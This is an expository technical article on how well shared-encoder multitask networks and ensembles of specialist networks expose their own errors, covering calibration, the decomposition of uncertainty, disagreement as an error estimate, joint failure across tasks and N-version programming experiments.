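# Uncertainty in shared-representation multitask models compared with ensembles of specialist models

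## Shared models, specialist models and what calibration means

A multitask model is a neural network that performs several tasks on the same input. Its shared encoder turns the input into a set of internal activations, called the shared representation. For each task, a small network called a head computes the answer from that representation. The alternative is to train a specialist model for each task, with no parameters in common with the models for the other tasks. With separate networks, a popular way to find out which answers may be wrong is to compare the networks and distrust the answers on which they disagree. A single shared model leaves less to compare, and the evidence is mixed on how much less and on what could replace the comparison.

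A car's vision system, for example, may have to label every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian or sky (semantic segmentation) and estimate the distance to the surface at that pixel from a single camera (monocular depth estimation). In *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues (2024) built specialist models and a shared model for these tasks from the same parts. Their SegFormer only labels pixels, their DepthFormer only estimates distances, and their SegDepthFormer does both, with one encoder and two heads.

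### Why developers merge tasks

The most obvious reason to merge the models is speed. On street scenes, SegFormer takes 17.9 milliseconds per image and DepthFormer takes 17.6, so running one after the other takes about 35.5. SegDepthFormer produces both outputs in 22.0 milliseconds. The saving is large because most of the computation is in the encoder, which the merged model runs only once.

Developers also hope that sharing a model across tasks will improve its answers. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, argue that what a network learns for one task can help it with another, because cues about distance help to separate objects and labels help to estimate distance. Training on three tasks together raised their segmentation score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 59.4%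 to 63.4%. But the gain depends on how the developer balances the tasks. With equal weights on the three training losses, the score fell to 50.1%. Landgraf and colleagues found their specialists slightly more accurate than their merged model.

Merging has since gone well beyond two or three tasks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift among developers from designing a separate model for each use to training one large network and adapting it to many uses.

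### Four designs and two kinds of warning

A developer chooses whether tasks share a representation and whether to train replicates, which are several models for the same task that differ in random start, data order, data subset or design. Replicates of a whole neural network form a deep ensemble when the developer averages their predictions and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty. Together, the two choices give four designs.

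| Design | Networks to run | Answers per pixel to "how far away?" |
|---|---|---|
| One multitask model | 1 | 1 |
| Ten replicates of the multitask model | 10 | 10 |
| One specialist per task | 2 | 1 |
| Ten replicates of each specialist | 20 | 10 |

Landgraf and colleagues trained all four, with ten members per ensemble. Running that many replicates is slow. The multitask ensemble took 743 milliseconds per image, and the two specialist ensembles together took nearly 1,300.

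The last column matters because people use "disagreement between specialists" for two different events. Suppose ten depth networks estimate the distance at one pixel, and their estimates range from 8 to 31 metres. They are all estimating the same quantity, so most of them must be far from the true distance. This spread among replicates is disagreement in the strict sense. A cross-task inconsistency occurs when networks predict different quantities but their outputs cannot both be true of the same scene, as when the segmentation network labels a pixel "sky" and the depth network puts it 6 metres away.

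With one specialist per task, there is no disagreement in the strict sense, because each question gets exactly one answer. A team that replaces a single segmentation network and a single depth network with one multitask model therefore loses no disagreement. It may lose some cross-task inconsistency that would have warned of errors, since both answers now come from one representation and can be wrong in ways that are consistent with each other. Even with separate networks, cross-task inconsistency is a coarse warning. The label "car" is compatible with a distance of 12 metres or 40, so a bad depth estimate will often not conflict with it.

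Kendall and colleagues write that one advantage of a single model is that it ensures its task outputs agree. "Ensures" seems too strong. Their training objective adds up one loss per task and has no term that penalises a label for contradicting a distance, and their probability model treats the tasks' answers as independent given the network's output. Any agreement comes from the shared encoder. Although useful, this agreement can hide errors from anyone relying on disagreement as a warning, because two heads that use the same faulty representation can give consistent but wrong outputs.

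### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, described the two kinds of uncertainty usually distinguished in computer vision. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data would not remove it. In their images, it was high at the edges of objects, on reflective surfaces and at long range. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. It was high for things that were rare in the training images, including people.

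They estimated aleatoric uncertainty by having the network also output a variance for each pixel. For epistemic uncertainty, they ran the network fifty times, switching off random activations each time, and measured how much the predictions varied. For depth, increasing the training data from a quarter of the set to half and then to all of it cut the epistemic variance from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance barely changed (0.506, 0.521, 0.485). When they tested the fully trained model on indoor scenes from an unrelated dataset, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87, while the aleatoric variance barely changed, at 0.461.

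The textbook pattern holds less well for labels. In the same test with a segmentation network, the epistemic measure grew almost ninefold on the unfamiliar scenes, as it should, but the aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Some leakage of this kind appears nearly everywhere. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) took twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions for an image, split each spread into the two parts with a standard formula, and checked whether the parts carried different information. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they put the unavoidable part at 0.45 at most. These results are a reason to doubt the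 estimates, though the definitions are sound. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise warns that the two numbers only approximate the true uncertainties and that their faithfulness needs checking.

Epistemic uncertainty matters most when comparing the designs. A blurred edge in an image is equally blurred for all ten replicates. But if the camera records an overturned lorry and the training images contained none, nothing in the data makes the replicates agree, and the spread of their predictions can reveal this uncertainty.

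### Calibration and expected calibration error

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer. Calibration is the match between that stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

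$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test set can check this for every value of $p$, so in practice one sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares, in each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

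$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the number of all predictions. Take 100 labelled pixels with three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Pixels | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
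| 0.55 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.06. Comparing only the overall averages would make the model look better calibrated than it is. Its mean confidence is 0.81 and its accuracy 0.79, a gap of only 0.02, because its underconfidence in the lowest group partly cancels its overconfidence in the upper two. The same cancelling can happen inside a bin, so the ECE depends somewhat on how the bins are drawn.

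Distances need a different test, since an estimate of 14.2 metres is never exactly right. Kendall and Gal checked how often the true distance fell within a given range of the predicted distribution. If the network's 90% range contains the true distance for 90% of the pixels, the distance estimates are calibrated at that level.

Guo and colleagues found that the image networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade or two earlier but badly overconfident. This well-known finding does not apply to all later designs. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on training for calibration, cites a 2021 comparison in which newer architectures such as Vision Transformers were both accurate and well calibrated.

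### Why a calibrated model can still hide its errors

A second model could also get 79 of the 100 pixels right but assign a confidence of 0.79 to every one of them. Its ECE would be zero, but its confidence scores would be useless for flagging errors, because the 21 wrong pixels would have the same score as the rest. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so a model can be well calibrated even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

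Ranking measures test how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones. The most common is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Perfect sorting scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The model that assigns 0.79 to every answer scores 0.5, while the model in the table scores about 0.67 despite its worse ECE.

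An operator might refuse to use the most doubtful answers, so a second measure is the accuracy of the answers that remain. Discarding the 20 least confident pixels in the table raises accuracy from 0.79 to 0.825, and discarding the next 30 raises it to 0.90. Plotting accuracy against the fraction of pixels kept gives an accuracy-coverage curve. For the uniform model, this curve is flat on average.

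Landgraf and colleagues use a third approach. They set a threshold and count every pixel above it as uncertain. One of the measures they report is the share of wrong pixels that the threshold catches. For the model in the table, a cut-off at the mean confidence of 0.81 catches 16 of the 21 errors. Such figures need careful interpretation, because a stricter threshold will catch more errors in any model. Moving the threshold from the mean to the median uncertainty raised the share for their merged model from 0.59 to 0.85 with no change in the network.

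How well a method is calibrated is a poor predictor of how well it ranks. Across the methods that Mucsányi and colleagues compared on ImageNet, the correlation between the AUROC for detecting errors and the quality of the ECE was 0.09. Temperature scaling shows why. It divides a trained network's raw scores by a single number, which is chosen on held-out data and is the same for every image. This can correct general overconfidence, but it adds no evidence about which images are difficult. In their tests, it improved the ECE drastically and left the ranking almost unchanged.

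### What queryable uncertainty would have to offer

Queryable uncertainty is uncertainty that a user or program can request from a deployed model for a given input and task. Some quantities called uncertainty don't meet this definition. For example, Kendall and colleagues train their multitask model with a noise parameter for each task, which they call task uncertainty. This parameter balances the training losses, but it has the same value for every image, so it cannot flag individual images as uncertain.

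The value must also be specific to the task. A blank wall that fills the image may be easy to label, but its distance may be very hard to estimate, so a single value for the whole scene would be misleading for one task or the other.

A confidence value for several tasks together is harder to get right and much less studied. A braking system, for example, acts when an object is both a pedestrian and closer than 10 metres. Suppose the label and the distance each have a confidence of 0.9 on 100 pixels, and both are perfectly calibrated, so 10 labels and 10 distances are wrong. If the errors fall on the same 10 pixels, both answers are right on 90 pixels. If they fall on 20 different pixels, both are right on 80. If the errors are independent, about one pixel has both answers wrong, and about 81 have both right. The separate confidences are the same in all three cases. Independence is a risky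 assumption for a model whose heads use the same representation.

Current practice mostly handles calibration one task at a time. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, call calibration in multitask learning comparatively underexplored. They test a network that predicts 40 attributes of a face, for which conventional methods need 40 separate calibrators. Their method avoids this by training the network and calibration together, but they still score each task separately and average the results, and they leave measures designed for multitask problems to future work. An average over 40 tasks cannot show whether the errors are concentrated on the same faces.

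Finally, someone has to test the uncertainty values against real errors under the conditions of use, checking both ranking and calibration. For example, Landgraf and colleagues' merged camera model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028 on clear streets and 0.078 on the same streets in thick simulated fog.

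## What disagreement between models measures and what sharing removes from it

When several networks estimate the distance to the same wall, the spread of their estimates depends only on the errors that differ between them. An error that all the networks share shifts every estimate equally and leaves the spread unchanged. Replacing the separate networks with several heads on one encoder can make each estimate more accurate, but it can also cause the heads to share much of the remaining error, which can't be detected by comparing their estimates.

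### Shared and private error

Suppose $M$ members answer the same question about the same input. A member may be a complete network or one of several heads on a common encoder. The answer of member $m$ is

$$f_m = y + s + h_m$$

where $y$ is the true value, $s$ is the shared error, which is the same for all members on that input, and $h_m$ is the member's private error. For simplicity, let both kinds of error average zero over many inputs, and let the private errors be independent of each other and of $s$, with the same variance $\mathrm{Var}(h)$.

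The members' average answer $\bar f$ has the error $s + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m h_m$, and the variance of that error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{M}.$$

Adding members wears down the private error and does nothing about the shared error.

To measure the spread, one subtracts the average answer from each member's answer. Both $y$ and $s$ occur in every answer and in the average, so they cancel:

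$$f_m - \bar f = h_m - \bar h.$$

The usual variance estimate, $\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2$, therefore has an expected value of $\mathrm{Var}(h)$. Adding members makes it a more precise estimate of $\mathrm{Var}(h)$, but it still gives no information about $s$.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter.

| | Five separate networks | Five heads on one encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error variance | 0 | 0.5 |
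| Private error variance | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Error variance of one member | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Expected spread | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Error variance of the average | 0.2 | 0.52 |

A single head on the shared encoder is more accurate than a separate network. But its typical error is $\sqrt{0.6}\approx 0.77$, while the spread among heads is $\sqrt{0.1}\approx 0.32$, so the spread understates the error by a factor of about 2.4. For the separate networks, the spread matches the typical error. The spread understates the error of the heads' average even more. An operator who assumed that all the error was private would expect the average to be off by $\sqrt{0.1/5}\approx 0.14$, but its typical error is 0.72.

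For example, if a wall is 20 metres away, five heads might estimate its distance from a single input as 21.1, 20.3, 20.9, 20.5 and 20.7 metres. The variance of these estimates is 0.10, as in the table. All five are too high, and their average is off by 0.7 metres, more than twice their standard deviation.

Averaging also reduces error little when most of the error is shared. Averaging two separate networks brings the error variance down to 0.5, and averaging heads on the shared encoder can't bring it below 0.5, however many heads there are.

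The zero for separate networks is an idealisation, because networks trained on the same data usually share some error too. The loss occurs when all the members depend on one encoder, so not every multitask design suffers it. Landgraf and colleagues trained ten replicates of their merged model, each with its own encoder, so encoder errors that differed between replicates still showed up in the spread.

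In the extreme case, the private error disappears. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, trained networks with 100 heads on one shared body to classify small images. The heads differed at first, but in some experiments, though not all, the variance between them fell almost to zero after long training. The heads then made nearly the same predictions, so measures that rely on disagreement could understate the uncertainty. These results are preliminary.

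### What large and small disagreement prove

For squared error, an identity that researchers usually credit to Krogh and Vedelsby connects these quantities on every single input, with no assumption about independence:

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2.$$

The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the ambiguity, which is the spread calculated by dividing by $M$ instead of $M-1$. For the five estimates of the wall, the members' average squared error is 0.57 and the ambiguity is 0.08, so the squared error of their average is 0.49, the square of 0.7. The same formula applies to the table's expected values, giving 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52 for the heads and 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 for the separate networks.

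An operator can compute the ambiguity without knowing the true distance. Since the left side of the identity is never negative, the members' average squared error must be at least as large as the ambiguity. Large disagreement therefore proves that at least some members are badly wrong. But when the ambiguity is as small as 0.08, all five estimates could be nearly right or all could be 50 metres off. This is true both for separate networks and for heads on one encoder, but sharing an encoder makes small, uninformative disagreement more common.

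The identity also explains why the best individual models need not make the best ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on images, graphs, tables and text, with ensembles of four or eight networks. They stopped training either each network when its own validation loss stopped improving, or all of them together when the ensemble's validation loss did. Joint stopping meant longer training, which generally made the individual networks' probabilities worse but lowered the ensemble's error. Greater disagreement does not consistently explain the lower error, because measured diversity rose on one dataset, fell on another and barely changed on the other two.

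### Entropy and mutual information

Class labels need a different decomposition. For other convex losses, including the usual loss for classifiers, the ensemble's loss is still the members' average loss minus a non-negative term. But Fredsgaard and Schmidt note that this term depends on the true label when the members' probabilities are averaged, which is the usual practice. An operator therefore cannot compute it on unlabelled images.

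The common substitute uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

With two classes, entropy runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even split. Let $p_m$ be the class probabilities from member $m$ and $\bar p$ their average. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

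The epistemic part of the uncertainty is the mutual information between the predicted label and the choice of ensemble member, which is how much one would learn about the label by finding out which member made the prediction. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the two parts to consulting several doctors. Either every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, or the doctors are each confident but disagree. The averaged probabilities can be the same in both situations. In the table below, four ensemble members assign a probability to "pedestrian" in an image that contains one.

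| Probabilities from the four members | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

If all four members output 0.40, they all get the label wrong in the same way. The epistemic part is zero, but the total is high, so an operator who looks at the total still gets a warning. The decomposition wrongly attributes the members' common ignorance to noise in the data. If all four output 0.01, the total is low too, and the operator gets no warning. So with a shared encoder, an operator can still detect shared errors if the heads' probabilities become less confident when the representation is poor.

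Other critics of the decomposition object that mutual information is highest when the members split evenly between confident, opposite answers, although probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 look more like complete ignorance. With two classes, the first case gives 1 bit and the second only about 0.28 bits. Heiss and colleagues report this objection and answer that both cases should count as very high epistemic uncertainty. They note that common networks tend to give extreme probabilities far from their training data, so the members' confidence there is not evidence that the data are noise-free. Their answer seems sensible, though it means giving up on interpreting the exact value of the mutual information.

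### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

Disagreement can also be surprisingly good at estimating error without the correct labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice and counted how often the two copies chose different labels for new images. That rate was close to the share of images that one copy got wrong. For each of four ways of making the copies differ, they trained 100 networks on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

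| What differed between the copies | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and random start | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Random start only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Copies trained on the same images disagreed about three percentage points less often than they erred, as expected if the common data led them to make some of the same errors. The two rates were still very close.

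Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated for every class. Here the ensemble's confidence in a class is the share of members that vote for it. For two classes, the proof is short. Take all images on which a fraction $q$ of the members vote "cat" and the rest vote "dog". Two randomly chosen members disagree with probability

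$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q).$$

Because the ensemble is calibrated, the true labels of these images in effect behave like the votes of one more member. A fraction $q$ of the images are cats, which a random member gets wrong with probability $1-q$. The other $1-q$ are dogs, which it gets wrong with probability $q$. The error rate is therefore $2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate. At $q=0.8$, both rates are 0.32. Since they are equal for each value of $q$, they are equal for the whole dataset.

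The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of calibration, which rules out large shared errors. Suppose that all heads on a shared encoder give the same wrong answer on 5% of images and are right on the rest. They never disagree, so the method would estimate an error of zero. The theorem does not apply here, because calibration requires unanimous votes to be right every time, and these are right 95% of the time. For imperfect calibration, Jiang and colleagues proved that the gap between disagreement and test error is at most a calibration error summed over all classes. In their CIFAR-10 runs, that bound was between 0.044 and 0.101, and the actual gaps were between 0.012 and 0.033.

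Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error directly. Their experiments also count against assuming that calibration carries over from old data. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test images and on a related collection that adds images from another source. On both sets, calibration errors grew as they included images with more disagreement, and calibration was worse overall on the related collection.

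Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that labels are needed unless calibration is already known to hold. They also tested networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The equality held roughly for many combinations of training and test style but failed for some, such as networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches.

The objection to the theorem is sound, but the empirical pattern remains. Kirsch and Gal themselves found that test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and they say the proposed calibration measures do not explain why. For an operator, disagreement is a promising estimate of the error rate on familiar data, but it is unsafe to use on unfamiliar data. In either case, it estimates the rate over a whole dataset. Disagreement on individual images can be well above or below the actual error, but these differences roughly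 cancel across the dataset.

Kirsch and Gal also point out that this disagreement rate measures total uncertainty, including the aleatoric part, and that the theorem does not need several networks. If a single calibrated network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, two labels drawn at random from its probabilities differ 32% of the time, which is also how often one such label is wrong. If a multitask model is calibrated on a task, its own probabilities are therefore enough to estimate its error rate there, without replicates. Replicates are still useful if they improve the calibration or separate right answers from wrong ones better than a single model's confidence does.

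### Repairing the spread with one factor

One way to correct a spread that is too small is to multiply it by a constant factor. If the shared error variance is always five times the private one, a member's error variance is always six times the spread. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, but we can find the factor on a validation set with known answers by dividing the members' average squared error by their average spread. For the heads in the earlier example, this is 0.6 divided by 0.1, which gives 6, or about 2.4 for standard deviations. The factor for heads on real encoders has to be measured by experiment.

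Problems arise when the ratio of shared to private error varies between inputs. In a hypothetical case, half of the validation images are clear and half are dark, and the system is later given foggy images.

| Images | Shared | Private | Actual error variance | Spread | Spread × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Dark | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Fog, not in the validation set | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

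The rescaled spread matches the actual error variance of 0.6 on average over the validation set, but it is three times too high on clear images and much too low on dark ones. Rescaling doesn't improve the ranking of the images, because multiplying every value by six leaves their order unchanged. In fog, the rescaled value is too low by a factor of five, and nothing in the validation set indicated this error.

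The repair would work if the private error were proportional to the shared error. That may sometimes be roughly true, but ordinary training doesn't enforce it.

For classification, the corresponding correction is temperature scaling. With an ensemble, one can fit a separate temperature for each member or a common one for the combined prediction. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found the common temperature preferable, though the gains were often modest. On CIFAR-10, fitting each network separately improved the calibration of the individual networks but worsened the ensemble's.

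### Calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty jointly

A single temperature also cannot correct errors in opposite directions, because it makes all predictions more confident or all of them less confident. An ensemble may overestimate the noise in familiar data and underestimate its epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar data. Heiss and colleagues say this usually happens when training constrains the networks too strongly. Lowering the temperature then worsens the overconfidence on unfamiliar data, while raising it worsens the underconfidence on familiar data.

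Their method, JUCAL, uses two constants. Let $f_m(x)$ be the raw scores of member $m$ for input $x$, and let $\bar f(x)$ be their average. The softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. JUCAL computes

$$\bar p(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f(x)+c_2\,\bigl(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant $c_1$ acts as a temperature on every member and mainly adjusts aleatoric uncertainty. The constant $c_2$ scales the members' distances from their average and mainly adjusts epistemic uncertainty. The method tests many pairs of values and keeps the pair with the lowest negative log-likelihood on validation data, a score that heavily penalises giving the true label a low probability.

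An example with two members and two classes shows the benefit of the second constant. A prediction's log-odds are the difference between its two raw scores. On a familiar image, the members give log-odds of 2.0 and 2.2, and the averaged probability is 0.89. On an unfamiliar image, they give 0.6 and 3.6, and the averaged probability is 0.81. With $c_1=1$ and $c_2=3$, the familiar image stays at 0.89 because the members barely disagree, while the unfamiliar one drops to 0.54. A single temperature on the averaged probabilities could also lower the unfamiliar image to 0.54, but it would lower the familiar one to 0.56.

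In a preliminary paper, Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters. They used six text-classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. JUCAL lowered the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. On most of the datasets, an ensemble of five models calibrated with JUCAL did better than one of fifty calibrated with a single temperature. JUCAL also improved the ranking of inputs by uncertainty, whereas applying a temperature to the averaged probabilities left the ranking unchanged. With more training data, the estimated epistemic part of the larger ensembles' uncertainty fell on all six tasks and the aleatoric part showed no consistent trend, as the definitions require.

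JUCAL does not solve the problem of shared error. If all members give the same scores for an input, then $f_m(x)-\bar f(x)$ is zero, and changing $c_2$ has no effect. JUCAL can correct disagreement that is present but too small, provided it is larger where the ensemble knows less. The text experiments used separately fine-tuned models, so they don't show how much useful disagreement several heads on one encoder would provide.

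### Joint failure across tasks

So far, all members have performed the same task. In a multitask model, the heads perform different tasks, and an error in the shared representation can make several predictions wrong at once. As in the earlier braking example, calibration on each task does not show how often this happens.

If the answers to three tasks are each wrong on 5% of images and the errors are independent, all three are wrong together on $0.05^3$ of the images, or 0.0125%. If the same cause produces every error, all three are wrong together on 5% of the images, 400 times as often. In the table below, the common cause makes all three answers wrong whenever it occurs, and any other errors are independent.

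| Share of images with the common cause | Each task wrong | All three wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 1% | 5% | 1.01% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If a common cause makes all the tasks fail together on only 1% of images, joint failure is about 80 times as frequent as under independence, although that cause accounts for just a fifth of each task's errors. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated on each task in all three cases.

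Whether the common cause is harmful depends on the use. A program that needs all three answers to be right does better with it, since 95% of images then have no errors, compared with 85.7% if errors were independent. A program that uses one task to catch errors in another does much worse. Someone writing the safety case for such a system might multiply the three error rates and estimate 125 joint failures per million images, when the true number could be as high as 50,000.

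Measuring joint failure is not difficult in principle, since it only requires labelling the same images for all three tasks and counting those where all three answers are wrong. Among 10,000 images, we would expect about 1 joint failure if the errors were independent and about 100 if the common cause affected 1% of the images, so even a moderate test set would reveal the difference. But the count only gives a rate for the whole test set. To warn about a particular image, a model would have to output a joint probability for the three answers.

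### The theoretical case for sharing

Learning theory supplies the main argument on the other side, which is that sharing reduces the error itself. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, analysed a learner that meets many related tasks and learns one set of features for all of them. His example is handwriting. A processing step that removes small rotations and shifts from an image helps with recognising every letter, so data for all letters can contribute to learning it. For $T$ tasks, the number of examples needed per task grows at most in proportion to

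$$a+\frac{b}{T},$$

where $a$ reflects the examples that a task would need if the right features were already known, and $b$ measures the complexity of the possible feature sets. If $a$ were 100 and $b$ were 10,000, the expression would be 10,100 for a single task, 1,100 for ten tasks and 200 for a hundred.

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, bound the error directly. They consider $T$ tasks with $n$ training examples each, and compare the learned model with the best possible combination of one representation and $T$ heads. With high probability, the extra error, averaged over tasks, is typically at most of the order of

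$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{nT}}+\frac{B}{\sqrt{n}},$$

plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. The part with $A$ is the cost of learning the representation. It shrinks as tasks are added, even if each task has few examples, because every task's data help to train the encoder. The part with $B$ is the cost of learning the heads, for which each task has only its own $n$ examples.

Adding tasks can make the shared error $s$ smaller, and this could improve accuracy more than averaging separate networks does. If sharing reduced $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ from 0.5 to 0.15, with the private variance still at 0.1, the average of five heads would have an error variance of 0.17, lower than the 0.2 of the five separate networks. The spread would still understate a head's typical error, now by a factor of about 1.6. The bounds concern only the model's accuracy, which depends on the size of both errors. They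 don't cover how misleading the spread is, which depends on the ratio between the two errors.

The bounds also depend on how well one representation can serve all the tasks. Maurer and colleagues measure the extra error relative to the best shared representation, and they say they hope that representation's own error is small. It may not be if two tasks need conflicting features. They also identify conditions under which sharing is not worth the effort. They assume that a task's test inputs come from the same distribution as its training inputs, so their guarantee does not cover a vision model trained on images of clear streets and then used in fog.

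Maurer and colleagues bound an average over tasks, which does not determine how often the tasks fail together. In the example with three tasks, the average error is 5% whether all three fail together on 125 images in a million or on 50,000.

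## How independent specialist models are in practice

Comparing separate networks works as a check only if their errors differ, and giving each network its own parameters doesn't guarantee that. Decades ago, software engineers relied on the same assumption, that separately developed programs would make different errors, and they tested it with programs written by people.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

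In N-version programming, several programmers or teams independently write the same program, and a voter selects the majority output. Its proponents assumed that the programs would fail independently, so that two or more would rarely fail on the same input. Some also suggested running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and treating every output they agreed on as correct. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested experimentally whether such programs fail independently.

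In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine, California, each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

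Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed. Distance between the programmers did little to prevent shared failures. One of the Virginia programs failed on 71 inputs, and two of the Irvine programs failed on all 71 of those inputs.

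About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, and they found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these faults. The students had no contact with each other, but they made the same mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard.

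The count of 1,255 somewhat overstates the danger for anyone who compares outputs. Each program returned 241 values per input, and any wrong value counted as a failure, so two programs could fail on the same input and still disagree. The result also comes from one small application. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it doesn't work. Proponents of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software requires.

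Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this again. The early results resemble those of the older experiments. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which voting among three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, Nogueira and colleagues found that combining models improved reliability less than half as much as independence would predict.

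### Why separately trained networks repeat each other's mistakes

Networks trained for the same task often have much in common, most obviously their training data. The CIFAR-10 experiments by Jiang and colleagues showed signs of its effect. If the training data contain no overturned lorries, or if someone has labelled a whole batch of them as bridges, every network trained on the data has the same gap or learns the same mistake.

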